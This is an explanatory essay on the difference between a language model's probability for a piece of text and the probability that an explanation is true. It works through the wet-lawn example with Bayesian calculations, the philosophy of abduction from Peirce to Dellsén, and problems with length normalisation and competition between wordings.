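# Probable text and probable truth: language model likelihood in abductive reasoning

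## Two meanings of "likely"

Abduction is reasoning from an observation to a hypothesis that would explain it, as when a doctor infers a disease from symptoms. Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, now produce explanations on request by computing which pieces of text are likely to come next. People who ask for a likely explanation mean one that is likely to be true. These two meanings of "likely" are easy to confuse because a chatbot's answer reads as a statement about the world, while the probabilities used to produce it are probabilities of text.

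Suppose the lawn is wet this morning but the street is dry. Rain, a sprinkler or a burst pipe under the grass might explain the wet lawn. *What Kind of Reasoning (if any) is an LLM actually doing?* (Floridi, Morley and colleagues, 2025) introduces abduction with a wet lawn, where rain is the first guess and a sprinkler the rival. The dry street is evidence against rain, which would have wet the street too. A new premise like this can undermine an abductive conclusion such as "it rained", whereas a valid deduction stays valid whatever premises are added.

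### From prompt to answer

Suppose someone gives a language model the prompt "The lawn is wet this morning but the street is dry. The most likely explanation is that". The software splits the prompt into tokens, which are words or parts of words. The model then computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one, called the next-token distribution. In an example from *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026), the token after "So long and thanks for" has a 0.44 probability of being "all" and a 0.33 probability of being "the", with smaller probabilities for "your" and "that".

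To write a sentence, the program picks one token, appends it to the prompt and runs the model again on the longer text. The probability of a whole continuation is the product of the steps:

P(w₁ … wₙ | prompt) = P(w₁ | prompt) × P(w₂ | prompt, w₁) × … × P(wₙ | prompt, w₁ … wₙ₋₁)

If a language model gives "all" a probability of 0.44, and "the" a probability of 0.77 after "all", then the probability of "all the" is 0.44 × 0.77, or about 0.34. From here on, "text probability" means the probability a language model gives to a particular string of tokens after a given prompt.

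What a reader may infer from an answer depends on how the program picks each token. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token, so it gives the same output every time. That output tends to be generic and repetitive, which is why, according to Jurafsky and Martin, people don't use greedy decoding with large models. Because it picks the best token one step at a time, it can also miss a continuation whose overall probability is higher. Programs usually use sampling instead, drawing each token at random in proportion to its probability. A setting called temperature changes these probabilities before the draw. In the textbook's four-word example, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.1 raises the probability of "all" from 0.44 to 0.95, while a temperature of 100 gives every word a probability of about 0.25.

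So if the model answers that the sprinkler came on overnight, one can't tell from the answer alone how probable that string was, or whether another string was more probable. One would have to read off the probabilities or sample many answers. Changing the temperature also changes how often the model gives the sprinkler answer, even though the evidence about the lawn stays the same.

Jurafsky and Martin explain that a text predictor can answer questions because its training text contains many questions followed by answers, which makes an answer a probable continuation of a question. If a prompt asks who wrote *The Origin of Species* and signals that an answer should follow, the model gives a high probability to "Charles" and then to "Darwin". The probable text is also the true answer here, and cases like this are a good part of why text probability looks like a guide to truth. The lawn is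 a harder case because presumably nobody has written down what happened on it last night, whereas many books name Darwin. The model has only the prompt and what it learned from text about lawns, weather and plumbing in general.

None of this shows that a model merely echoes word frequencies. In *The Philosophy of Language Models*, Millière and Buckner (2026) use the term "redescription fallacy" for inferring, from the fact that a model was trained to predict tokens, that predicting tokens is all it does. A network may do a good deal of computation to produce its probabilities. Most chatbots have also gone through post-training, a later stage that rewards preferred or correct answers, so their probabilities differ from those of a base model, which has learned only to predict text.

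### Proposing and choosing

The American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce (1839–1914) gave abduction its logical form. *Wiring the 'Why'* (Salimi, Parnian and colleagues, 2026), a survey of abduction in language models, reproduces his schema. Someone notices a surprising fact and sees that it would be unsurprising if a certain hypothesis were true, which gives them reason to suspect that the hypothesis is true. For example, a wet lawn beside a dry street is mildly surprising, but it is just what one would expect if the sprinkler had run, so there is reason to suspect that it ran. On the standard reading, Peirce meant "suspect" in a weak sense, so abduction proposes a hypothesis but leaves open whether to believe it.

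Most philosophers now use "abduction" in a stronger sense. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Abduction* (2011) separates the historical sense, in which explanatory reasoning generates hypotheses, from the modern sense, in which it justifies them. In the modern sense, also called "inference to the best explanation", a reasoner accepts the hypothesis that explains the evidence better than its rivals do. Salimi and colleagues combine both senses in a two-stage definition, in which a reasoner first proposes candidate hypotheses and then chooses among them, perhaps by how simple they are or how well they cohere with what the reasoner already knows.

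The discovery of Neptune had both stages, since someone had to think of an eighth planet before anyone could judge it the best explanation. Early in the nineteenth century, astronomers found that Uranus strayed from the orbit that Newton's theory predicted on the assumption that there were only seven planets. One possible explanation was that Newton's theory was wrong, but according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the theory's long record of success made this a poor explanation. John Couch Adams and Urbain Leverrier independently proposed an eighth planet and judged it the best explanation, and observers found the planet soon afterwards.

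The same is true of the lawn example. Rain, a sprinkler and a burst pipe make a reasonable list, but it omits dew, which can soak grass while asphalt stays dry. If dew was the cause, someone who judges the three candidates perfectly will still pick a false one. Including odd candidates is therefore useful when proposing explanations, because a false one does little harm as long as someone rejects it later. Mistakes do more harm when choosing between explanations, because the order of the candidates decides what a person ends up believing.

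Research on language models often uses "abduction" for both generating explanations and choosing among them. Some benchmarks give the model a list of explanations and count how often it picks the right one, while others ask it to write an explanation. Salimi and colleagues connect this to a conflict between earlier findings. One survey suggests that abduction is easier for language models than deduction or induction, while another assessment finds that models strong at deduction often struggle with abduction. Results about abduction can differ when they come from different tasks.

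### Four things called likely

Ordinary speech would call the sprinkler "likely" on the strength of any of the following numbers.

| Quantity | For the sprinkler | What would make it go up |
|---|---|---|
| Text probability | How probable the model makes the string "the sprinkler came on overnight" after the prompt | It goes up when the prompt makes those words a more expected continuation. |
| Prior, P(H) | How probable it was, before anyone looked outside, that the sprinkler ran | It goes up when the household runs the sprinkler most nights. |
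| Likelihood, P(E\|H) | How probable a wet lawn and a dry street would be if the sprinkler had run | It goes up when the spray covers the grass and stops short of the street. |
| Posterior, P(H\|E) | How probable it is that the sprinkler ran, given the wet lawn and the dry street | It goes up when the prior or the likelihood rises relative to those of the rival explanations. |

H stands for the hypothesis and E for the evidence. Under Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a hypothesis in the light of evidence, the posterior is proportional to the likelihood times the prior. In a wet month rain has a high prior, but it has a low likelihood because it would usually have wet the street too. Suppose instead that a neighbour came over at four in the morning with a watering can and took care not to splash the road. That story makes the evidence almost certain, so its likelihood is near one, but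 it is still unreasonable to believe because its prior is tiny. The sprinkler can have a higher posterior than either if its prior and likelihood are both reasonably high. The theorem doesn't supply the numbers that go into it, so the prior has to come from elsewhere.

Text probability belongs to a string of tokens, while the other three concern states of affairs, so it has no place in that formula. Adding "From the first chapter of a murder mystery:" before the lawn prompt will probably raise the text probability of a continuation in which somebody hosed away the blood, though the actual grass hasn't changed. Replacing "the sprinkler came on" with "the irrigation system activated" also changes the text probability, though the hypothesis is the same.

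The word "likelihood" has three meanings here, each normal in its own setting. In everyday English it usually means something close to the posterior, the probability of the hypothesis given the evidence. Statisticians reserve it for P(E|H), the probability of the evidence given the hypothesis. Jurafsky and Martin use it for the probability of a token when they describe sampling as choosing points "according to their likelihood". A sentence such as "the model assigns this diagnosis a high likelihood" can therefore be read in at least three ways.

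The probability a language model gives a word can differ from the probability of the event the word describes, even when the event's probability is known. *Express Your Doubts* (Wagner and Abend, 2025) uses the example of a coin biased towards heads. Suppose it lands heads 60 times in 100. A model that continues a sentence about the toss will reflect how people write about coins, so its probability for "heads" need not be 0.6. Language models lean towards "heads" even when the prompt calls the coin fair. A model that scores a point for each correct guess of the next toss should output "heads" every time, so it should give that word a probability of 1. Wagner and Abend argue that to get the probability of the event, one should ask the model to include it in the answer, as "60 per cent".

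They object to reading event probabilities off token probabilities partly because this confuses what people say with what is true. The two probabilities would match if the training text consisted of faithful reports that mentioned events as often as they happen, but it doesn't. Wagner and Abend cite a finding that language models are biased towards describing bananas as green, presumably because writers seldom mention that a banana is yellow. Text about wet lawns could be skewed in the same way, since people have more reason to write about a burst pipe than about a sprinkler that comes on every night.

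### What it takes to track the truth

Text probability isn't a posterior, but it may still follow the truth well enough to be useful, much as the length of a column of liquid in a thermometer lets people tell the temperature. The usual term for this is "truth-tracking", which has a weak and a strong sense.

A score tracks truth in the weak sense if it ranks true claims above false ones. This is a matter of degree, which a tester can measure by collecting pairs of one true and one false claim and counting how often the true one scores higher. A score tracks truth in the strong sense if its ranking would also change with the facts.

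The strong sense derives from the philosopher Robert Nozick's account of knowledge. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nozick, Robert (1938–2002)* (1998) sets out its four conditions: the claim is true, the person believes it, the person would not believe it if it were false, and the person would believe it if it were true. The third condition, called sensitivity, rules out beliefs that are true only by luck. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Analysis of Knowledge* illustrates it with a traveller who sees a mirage and concludes that there is water ahead. There happens to be water at that spot, so the belief is true, but the traveller would have held it even if there had been none.

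Most epistemologists now reject sensitivity as a requirement on knowledge. Under this requirement, George can know that he has hands, since he would notice if he lost them, but he can't know that he isn't the handless victim of a deceiving demon, since the demon would fool him. Few philosophers want to accept both conclusions. This is a problem for a theory of knowledge, but sensitivity can still be used to describe how a score behaves.

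An old printed atlas meets the weak sense but not the strong one. It correctly lists Paris as the capital of France, and nearly all its other capitals are right too. If the French government moved to Lyon tomorrow, the atlas would still list Paris. The same is true of a language model with fixed weights and access only to its prompt. It may rank "Paris" far above "Lyon", and do as well on thousands of similar pairs, but the move would not change its ranking. Reynolds (2026), in *Grounding Without Corrective Control*, makes the general point that once training is fixed, new changes in the world cannot reach the output of a text-only system.

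A model does seem to be sensitive to facts established before its training. If Lyon had been the capital for centuries, the books would have said so, and the model would have learned to put Lyon first. Reynolds allows that a model can inherit corrections people made before training, if those corrections survive into the text and through the training. The strong sense, as used here, concerns changes that come later. It is also a property of the whole system, including any search tool or sensor the model can use. A model that is connected to a live moisture sensor on the street, or that can look up today's news, can respond to some of those changes.

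Facts can also reach a model through the prompt. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) measures truth-tracking as the strength of association between the information a model has seen and what it then claims. It reports 0.575 for a base model, on a scale where 0 means no association and 1 means a perfect one. A high score shows that the model's claims, unlike the atlas's, vary with the facts it is given. It is little evidence of whether those claims track facts that were not in the prompt.

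The description of the lawn doesn't include the cause. Suppose the grass is wet and the street is dry, the model ranks the sprinkler first, and the sprinkler did run. In the next garden the grass is also wet and the street dry, but because a pipe has burst. The same description produces the same ranking, which is now wrong. A person who had only the description would make the same mistake, but could check the water meter, which a model without tools can't do.

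A ranking of explanations could be useful whatever process produced it, even if, as Floridi and colleagues argue, language models only appear to perform abduction. A probable explanation is also not always the one that would give the most understanding. The philosopher Peter Lipton called these two qualities "likeliness" and "loveliness". The narrower, practical question is when a high text probability is a reason to believe an explanation, or at least a reason to test it, for example by checking the sprinkler.

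## What abduction requires of a likely explanation

Whether text probability can help with abduction depends on what a reasoner wants from an explanation. Peirce was mostly concerned with which hypotheses to try, and he cared little how probable they were. Later philosophers wanted to know which hypothesis to believe, so they put much more weight on its probability, but they still disagree about how to judge it.

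### Peirce on which hypothesis to try

Peirce's schema gives a reason to suspect that a hypothesis is true if it would make a surprising fact a matter of course, and a great many hypotheses can do that. Dellsén (2024), in *Abductive Reasoning in Science*, gives the example of a burning object that goes out in a vacuum. This is a matter of course if burning things combine with oxygen, as Lavoisier's theory says, but also if they release a substance called phlogiston into the air, since a vacuum has no air to receive it. The schema therefore gives a reason to suspect that each theory is true, although they contradict each other. Peirce saw this problem. Mohammadian, in *Beyond the Instinct-Inference Dichotomy*, quotes his example of a physicist who meets something odd in the laboratory. For all the physicist knows, the planets caused it, or the dowager empress of China did by pronouncing a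 mystical word a year earlier.

In *The Uncertainty of Scientific Results* (1896; *Collected Papers*, paragraph 1.120), Peirce argued against narrowing the field by starting with the most probable hypothesis. Scientists, he wrote, entertain hypotheses that are "almost wildly incredible", and the best one to take up is the one they could most readily refute if it were false. Next to that, being likely is a "trifling merit", because a likely hypothesis "falls in with our preconceived ideas", and those may be wrong. Scientists are trying to find such errors and will tend to miss them if they test only likely hypotheses. His argument is stronger for research than for everyday cases like the wet grass, where someone who has owned a sprinkler for years probably has quite good preconceived ideas.

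Peirce proposed ranking hypotheses by economy of "money, time, thought, and energy". Mohammadian illustrates this with the radio astronomers Arno Penzias and Robert Wilson, whose antenna picked up a faint noise in 1964 and 1965 even when they aimed it at dark sky. They could test whether New York City was the source by turning the antenna towards it. To test whether the pigeons nesting inside the antenna were the source, they had to evict the birds and wash away their droppings. Ruling out a recent atomic test took a long period of observation. The noise turned out to be radiation left over from the Big Bang, but New York was still the right hypothesis to test first because the test took almost no effort. Mohammadian stresses that a high rank on Peirce's list doesn't make a hypothesis closer to the truth. In the lawn example, a glance at the water meter might rule out a burst pipe, which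 is a reason to check it early even if nobody thinks a pipe has burst.

Probability is still useful for one thing, choosing which test to run. In the next paragraph of *The Uncertainty of Scientific Results*, Peirce called a hypothesis "practically no more than a question" and advised making it "as near an even bet as possible". A test is most informative when its result is hardest to predict. Settling an even bet yields one bit of information, while settling a question with odds of 93 to 7 yields about 0.37 of a bit on average. If two tests take the same resources, this is a reason to run the one with the less certain outcome, even if the other tests a more probable hypothesis.

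Economy can only order the hypotheses that somebody has thought of. Peirce also wanted to know why people ever think of true ones, since "trillions of trillions" are possible, yet a physicist gets close to the right one within a dozen guesses. He thought that random guessing could not have produced science in the time available, so the human mind must have some affinity with nature. He described this affinity as a guessing instinct. Paavola (2005), in *Peircean abduction*, quotes his estimate that it is "not strong enough to be oftener right than wrong", though it keeps people from being overwhelmingly wrong. Peirce compared it to a chick's instinct to peck at food. Ancestors who guessed badly about hunting, or about other people, would not have survived long.

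That origin also limits the instinct. Nobody's survival depended on guesses about atoms, and Peirce thought instinct was unreliable so far from everyday life. He had earlier rejected the idea altogether. As Paavola recounts, he argued in 1883 that if abduction were valid only because minds happen to fit the world, its conclusions would really be deductions from that unstated premise.

The evidence for a guessing instinct is weak. People remember the guesses that worked, and Peirce's story of picking a thief out of a row of waiters, without being able to say why, is an anecdote. But his claim was modest, because a guessing instinct can be wrong most of the time and still be useful if every guess is tested.

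### Harman and Lipton on what to believe

Often nobody can test an explanation, or a decision can't wait for the test. The American philosopher Gilbert Harman was concerned with what people may believe on the evidence they have, and in 1965 he named inference to the best explanation. The rule compares rival explanations, so it doesn't lead anyone to believe in both oxygen and phlogiston. Harman said little about what makes one explanation better than another. In the passage Dellsén reproduces, he suggests that a better explanation might be simpler, more plausible or less ad hoc, or might explain more, but he declines to go further.

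Plausibility is an awkward item on that list because, if "best" partly means "most plausible", the rule partly tells people to believe whatever they already find believable. Lipton (2000), in *Inference to the Best Explanation*, deals with this by separating likeliness from loveliness. The likeliest explanation is the one most probably true given all the evidence, and the loveliest is the one that would give the most understanding if it were true. For example, the explanation that opium puts people to sleep because it has a "dormitive power" is almost certainly true but gives hardly any understanding.

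Lipton accepts that scientists infer the explanation they judge likeliest, but he objects that "infer the likeliest explanation" is uninformative as advice. It is like saying that great chefs prepare the tastiest meals, which doesn't explain how they do it. An account of inference should describe the "symptoms of likeliness", the features people use to pick out a probably true explanation when they can't check directly. Lipton proposes that loveliness, the amount of understanding an explanation would give, is one such symptom, and that people use it as a guide to whether the explanation is true. Asking a language model for "the likeliest explanation" likewise sets a goal without specifying how to reach it.

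To defend the proposal, Lipton has to identify what makes an explanation lovely, show that people judge lovely explanations probable, and show that they do so because the explanations are lovely. His candidates for the first task are scope, precision, mechanism, unification and simplicity. For evidence he turns to Ignaz Semmelweis, who worked in the 1840s at a Vienna hospital where childbed fever was much more common in one maternity ward than in the other. Semmelweis set aside causes that would have affected both wards equally, such as epidemic influences in the district. He settled on infection by medical students, who came straight from autopsies to the ward with more cases. When he made them disinfect their hands, the fever declined. The infection hypothesis explained both the contrast between the wards and the contrast between fever rates before and after disinfection.

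Gijsbers (2011), in *Explanation and determination*, reads the case differently. Semmelweis had also suspected the priest, who passed through the first ward on his way to the dying. He got the priest to take another route, the death rate stayed the same, and he dropped the idea. According to Gijsbers, Semmelweis worked out what to test by searching for an explanation, but he decided what to accept from the test results, not from the loveliness of the hypotheses. This seems the better reading, and it puts Semmelweis closer to Peirce than to Lipton.

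### Detail and probability

Some qualities that make an explanation lovely also seem to make it less probable. In an example from Gijsbers, a man is carrying red roses. Perhaps he wants to surprise his girlfriend. Or perhaps he wanted to surprise her, bought tickets for a play by Euripides, remembered that she loathes Euripides, failed to get a refund and had only enough cash left for the cheapest flowers in the shop. The longer story is the better explanation because it accounts for his carrying roses when he could have been carrying tickets or a gold ring. It is also less probable, because it contains the shorter one and adds claims that could be false. In general, if B implies A, then P(B) can't be greater than P(A).

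Bas van Fraassen, a leading critic of inference to the best explanation, turned this into a general objection. He argued that a more explanatory theory must be more informative, and that a more informative theory can't be more probable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies that the second claim is obvious only where one theory extends the other. For example, Einstein's special relativity and Lorentz's ether theory make the same predictions. Physicists generally regard special relativity as the better explanation, but it is unclear in what sense it has more ways of being false.

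Lipton replies that when one explanation does extend another, the two don't compete, and inference to the best explanation is a choice among competitors. A scientist can accept both the dormitive power of opium and a detailed account of its chemistry, because they are compatible. The man with the roses could tell both stories truthfully. Likewise, someone who compares "the sprinkler came on" with "the sprinkler came on because a power cut reset its timer" is not choosing between rival causes of the wet lawn.

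These replies remove the contradiction, but they don't show that lovelier explanations are more likely to be true. Suppose two people pick mushrooms, eat them with a bottle of red wine and fall ill. Gijsbers points out that if CIA agents had poisoned the wine, that would explain the illness just as well as poisonous mushrooms would. These explanations do compete and are about equally lovely, yet nobody would hesitate to choose the mushrooms. A defender of Lipton could say that background knowledge rules out the CIA, but then background knowledge decides between the explanations and loveliness plays no part.

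The psychological evidence is mixed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes experiments by Tania Lombrozo in which people sometimes grossly overrated the probability of simple explanations relative to complicated ones. In other experiments, participants who gave more weight to explanatory considerations tended to make more accurate probability judgements. Dellsén thinks that different features of explanations correlate with truth in different subjects. Physicists have often done well by preferring theories that posit fewer things, but the molecular biologist Francis Crick warned that this preference can be dangerous in biology. Lipton himself concedes that it is unclear why ours should be "the loveliest of all possible worlds".

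### The wet lawn in numbers

Bayes' rule gives a way to compare explanations without the word "best". Suppose that on any given night the prior probability is 0.30 for rain, 0.10 for the sprinkler running and 0.001 for a pipe bursting. No two of these happen on the same night, and nothing else wets the lawn, so a wet lawn has exactly one of the three causes. Suppose also that each cause always soaks the grass. The likelihoods then depend only on how often each cause leaves the street dry.

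| Cause | Prior | Likelihood | Prior × likelihood | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rain | 0.30 | 0.02 | 0.0060 | 0.06 |
| Sprinkler | 0.10 | 0.9 | 0.0900 | 0.93 |
| Burst pipe | 0.001 | 0.8 | 0.0008 | 0.01 |

The products add up to 0.0968, which is P(E), the probability of finding a wet lawn and a dry street on a given morning. Dividing each product by that total gives the posteriors. Rain was three times as probable as the sprinkler before anyone looked outside, but the sprinkler is now fifteen times as probable as rain. The burst pipe accounts for the evidence almost as well as the sprinkler does, but pipes burst so rarely that it remains the least probable explanation.

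The calculation also shows how explaining more can make a hypothesis more probable. The likelihood of two facts together is a product:

P(wet lawn and dry street | H) = P(wet lawn | H) × P(dry street | H and wet lawn)

For rain this is 1 × 0.02, and for the sprinkler it is 1 × 0.9. Both explain the grass, but only the sprinkler also fits the street. Dellsén uses the same reasoning to defend scope, arguing that when two hypotheses have equal priors and explain one fact equally well, the one that also explains a second, unrelated fact will normally have the higher posterior. Gijsbers denies that scope is a sign of truth, since a theory with greater scope has more content and so more ways to be false. The extra content does lower the theory's prior, but once people know the further facts, explaining them can raise its probability by more than the extra content lowered it.

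### Where the numbers come from

That calculation depended entirely on six invented numbers, which a real reasoner would have to get from somewhere. Lipton's later answer, from 2004, was that explanatory judgement can supply both the priors and the likelihoods. Dellsén illustrates the idea with Samir Okasha's example of a doctor who examines an injured child and must decide between a pulled muscle and a torn ligament. The doctor prefers the ligament because children of that age often tear ligaments and rarely pull muscles, and because the symptoms are just what a torn ligament would produce. In Bayesian terms, the doctor has compared two priors and two likelihoods without assigning numbers to them. People are poor at explicit probability calculations, so a shortcut like this could be valuable.

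It is less clear what Lipton's advice adds to Bayesian reasoning. Most Bayesians let people start from any priors that obey the rules of probability. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy imagines a neighbour who thinks explanation has nothing to do with evidence, but happens to give the best explanations even higher priors than a follower of Lipton would. It is hard to say what the neighbour should do differently.

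Dellsén favours accounts on which the preference for good explanations comes from ordinary experience. If the electronic devices in someone's home have nearly always stopped working because a single part failed, that person has a reason to expect a single fault in the remote control that stopped working today. The past failures make the simple explanation more probable, so no separate rule in favour of simplicity is needed.

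The philosopher Igor Douven goes further than Lipton and proposes to change Bayes' rule itself, by giving a bonus to whichever hypothesis best explains the evidence. In Dellsén's slightly simplified version, the new probability of each hypothesis is

P_new(Hⱼ) = [P(Hⱼ) × P(E|Hⱼ) + bⱼ] / Σₖ [P(Hₖ) × P(E|Hₖ) + bₖ]

where b is a positive number for the best explanation and zero for the others. If the sprinkler gets a bonus of 0.1, its probability rises from 0.93 to 0.97 and that of rain falls from 0.06 to 0.03.

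Van Fraassen had already argued that any such bonus is irrational, because a bookmaker who knew the rule could offer its user a series of bets that each looked fair at the time but together guaranteed a loss. Douven replies that other benefits may outweigh this drawback. In his computer simulations, artificial reasoners tried to discover a coin's bias from repeated tosses. Those that used the bonus usually gave the true bias a high probability, such as 0.9 or 0.99, much sooner than those that used Bayes' rule, but they also gave high probabilities to false hypotheses more often.

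Dellsén points out two ways in which a coin makes this easy. The "best explanation" is the available bias closest to the observed frequency, so after 681 heads in 1,000 tosses, with biases in steps of ten per cent, it is 70 per cent. And a reasoner who has jumped to a false conclusion can keep tossing until the evidence corrects it. Nobody can repeat last night's events on the lawn, so the simulations are weak evidence for using a bonus in that case.

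### The best of a bad lot

Van Fraassen's most influential objection is that the true explanation may be missing from the list, as dew was from the first list for the wet lawn. The chosen explanation is then only "the best of a bad lot". Dellsén cites the history of biology to show that this happens. Charles Darwin, Francis Galton and August Weismann each defended a false theory of heredity in the nineteenth century, and nobody formulated the chromosome theory until the early twentieth.

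Adding dew to the calculation shows how omitting a cause can distort the posteriors. Suppose that heavy dew forms on 20 nights in 100, never on the same night as the other causes, and that it always soaks the grass but leaves the street dry nine times out of ten. Its prior times its likelihood is 0.18, twice the figure for the sprinkler. Dew then has a posterior of 0.65, and the sprinkler's falls from 0.93 to 0.33, although the sprinkler is still fifteen times as probable as rain.

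The ratio depends only on the two hypotheses in it, whereas the posterior of the sprinkler also depends on P(E), which is a sum over every possible cause, including those nobody has thought of. Dellsén concludes in *The Heuristic Conception of Inference to the Best Explanation* that explanatory judgement can usually show which of the available hypotheses is more probable, but not how probable it is. He makes an exception for cases, such as the atomic theory of matter, where there is good reason to think that every alternative, known or unknown, would be a very poor explanation.

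One reply to the objection is to add "none of the above" to the list, which guarantees that something on it is true. But "none of the above" makes no definite predictions, so we can't tell how well it explains anything. We also can't assume that it always explains worse than a definite hypothesis. If every explanation had a higher likelihood than its own negation, the evidence would raise the probability of every hypothesis on a complete list at once. Dellsén shows that this is impossible, because the probabilities must add up to one both before and after the evidence is taken into account.

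Lipton's defence starts from van Fraassen's apparent concession that scientists are good at ranking the theories they have. They rank theories in the light of background theories. If the rankings are reliable, Lipton argued, most of those background theories must be true, and since scientists once had to think of them too, they must be good at thinking of true theories. Dellsén answers that people can weigh evidence competently even when their background beliefs are false. Scientists at first ranked fixed continents above Alfred Wegener's theory of continental drift, because the geophysics of the time strongly suggested that continents couldn't move so fast. They reversed the ranking when the geophysics changed.

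Lipton and Alan Musgrave also proposed accepting the best explanation only if it is good enough. Nobody has said precisely how good it must be, and the scientists who accepted false theories in the past presumably thought theirs were good enough.

A weaker conclusion seems more promising. On Dellsén's view, the best available explanation can usually be accepted as a working hypothesis, one worth investigating next. Okasha's doctor can order tests on the ligament without yet believing that it is torn. But governments that act on climate change rely on the claim that humans are warming the planet, and it would not be enough for that claim to be the best explanation available so far. For such cases, Dellsén describes a slower process in which scientists keep collecting evidence and looking for better explanations. Each failure to find one makes it more plausible that none exists.

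When several good explanations remain, he recommends believing only what they have in common. Four leading hypotheses about the origin of life involve different nucleic acids, so one might accept that life began with some nucleic acid without deciding which one. In the lawn example, once dew is considered, it isn't safe to believe either the dew or the sprinkler explanation. But dew, the sprinkler and the burst pipe all imply that it didn't rain, which has a probability of about 0.98.

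### What each account demands of a score

Someone might replace these judgements with a number for each candidate explanation, from a language model or another source. How good the numbers need to be depends on how they will be used.

A reasoner who follows Harman and believes the top candidate needs a score that at least ranks true explanations above false ones. Lipton's version needs the same ranking, but the score could measure loveliness if lovelier explanations are more likely to be true. Neither version works unless the true explanation is among the candidates. Choosing a working hypothesis demands less, because the score only has to put the more probable of the available candidates first, and a mistake may waste no more than a test.

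Someone who wants to act on a posterior, or on Douven's adjusted version of it, needs a good ranking, but also needs explanations scored 0.93 to turn out true about 93 per cent of the time. The score also has to change with the evidence. If the street had been wet too, the three-cause calculation would have given rain 0.97 and the sprinkler 0.03. A score that still put the sprinkler first would be useless for deciding what to believe about the lawn, even if it had often been right on dry mornings.

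Proposing hypotheses, as Peirce understood it, requires only a score that places the true explanation among those someone has time to test more often than chance would, not one that tracks truth. Imagine a score that always placed the true cause somewhere in the first ten out of thousands, but never first. Someone with time for ten tests would always find the cause, even though the top candidate would always be wrong. Peirce would still want to know how much time and money each test takes, which a probability doesn't measure. His warning about preconceived ideas also applies, because a score that favours whatever most people would guess will tend to leave the true cause off the list in just those cases where most people would miss it.

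## What a model's text probability measures

Anyone with access to a model's token probabilities could compute the text probability of each explanation and rank the explanations by it. Text probability depends partly on how plausible an explanation is, but also on its length, its wording, and whether people would bother to write it down.

### Longer strings score lower

A string's probability is the product of its token probabilities, none of which is greater than one, so an extra token can never raise it and nearly always lowers it. If every token has a probability of 0.3, a four-token explanation has a text probability of about 0.008 and an eight-token explanation has about 0.00007. Researchers usually add the logarithms of the token probabilities instead of multiplying the probabilities themselves. Each logarithm is zero or negative, so the sum also falls as the string grows.

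A lower score for a longer explanation is sometimes justified. "The sprinkler came on because a power cut reset its timer" adds a cause to "the sprinkler came on", so it can't be more probable. But a longer sentence can also be less specific. "Something other than rain made the lawn wet" is longer than "it rained", yet in the three-cause calculation its posterior was 0.94, against 0.06 for rain.

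The problem is familiar from multiple-choice tests, where researchers often score each answer by its text probability. According to *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models* (2024), this method may often just pick the shortest answer. The usual remedy is length normalisation, which divides the summed logarithm by the number of tokens, L. This amounts to taking the geometric mean of the token probabilities:

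normalised score = P(w₁ … w_L | prompt)^(1/L)

Normalisation, however, lets predictable padding raise the score. Suppose "the sprinkler ran" has three tokens with a probability of 0.2 each, so its normalised score is 0.2. Adding "in the middle of the night" adds six tokens, which are easy to predict once the phrase has begun. If each has a probability of 0.5, the normalised score rises to 0.37. The longer claim can't be more probable than the shorter one, but its score is nearly twice as high. *MARS* (2024), a paper on measuring models' uncertainty, points out that normalised scores are not an actual probability distribution.

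These scores also depend on how the software splits words into tokens. In the tests in *Under the Influence* (2026), "himself" was two tokens while the other reflexive pronouns were one each, which affected comparisons between sentences for reasons unrelated to grammar. Dividing by the number of bytes or characters avoids this, but padding a text still improves its score.

### Many wordings for one claim

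Comparing the scores of two explanations of the same length can still mislead if one of them can be worded in more ways. Suppose, with invented numbers, that after the lawn prompt a model gives a probability of 0.10 to each of five strings: "the sprinkler came on", "the sprinkler ran", "the sprinkler was on", "the lawn sprinkler ran" and "the irrigation system ran". It gives 0.18 to "it rained", the only wording of the rain explanation with any probability, and the remaining 0.32 to other continuations. The most probable single string is "it rained", but the sprinkler explanation has a total probability of 0.50. Someone who compared only "the sprinkler ran" with "it rained" would wrongly conclude that the model gives rain the higher probability, although about half of its sampled answers would give the sprinkler explanation.

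Holtzman, West and colleagues (2021) named this problem in *Surface Form Competition*. Wordings of the same idea compete for a fixed amount of probability, so any one of them can have a lower probability than a string that expresses a less probable idea. In one of their examples, GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020, is asked which nation in North America has the most people. It gives "USA" a higher probability than "Canada", but it gives "U.S. of A." a lower probability than "Canada".

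The obvious solution is to add up the probabilities of all the wordings:

P(claim | prompt) = Σ P(wording | prompt), summed over every wording of the claim

Nobody can list every wording of a claim, though, and some strings are hard to assign to a claim. Wagner and Abend ask where "probably heads" belongs if the claims are "heads" and "tails".

Holtzman and colleagues proposed a correction that needs only one wording. It uses pointwise mutual information, the logarithm of how many times more probable a string becomes when the model sees the question. One of their examples asks why a bar closed. GPT-3 gives "it was crowded" a higher text probability than "it was 3 AM", though bars usually close at a fixed hour and not because they are full. The correction divides each probability by the probability of the same words after "because" alone:

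score = P(explanation | "The bar closed because") / P(explanation | "because")

A rare wording has a low probability in both places, so its rarity largely cancels out. With this score, "it was 3 AM" wins.

They compared scoring methods on 16 sets of multiple-choice questions, using GPT-2 and GPT-3 models of eight sizes. The corrected score came first or tied for first on 62 to 87 per cent of the sets, depending on the model. On COPA, a test that asks for the more plausible cause or effect of an event, it raised the accuracy of the largest GPT-3 model from 85.2 to 89.2 per cent.

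To test whether competition between wordings caused the poor raw scores, Holtzman and colleagues reversed the COPA questions. The model received each candidate in turn ("It was 3 AM so") and scored the same continuation ("the bar closed"), so no rival wordings were involved. In the original direction, changing "3 AM" to "3:30AM" lowered the log-probability of the explanation from about −16 to about −20. In the reversed direction, the score was about −12 either way, so the reversal does make the score less sensitive to wording. Its effect on accuracy is much less clear. Compared with raw text probability on the original questions, the reversal raised accuracy for four of the eight models, lowered it for three and left one unchanged. The largest model fell from 85.2 to 83.6 per cent. Holtzman and colleagues conclude that competition was the main cause of the poor raw scores, but these results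 only weakly support that conclusion.

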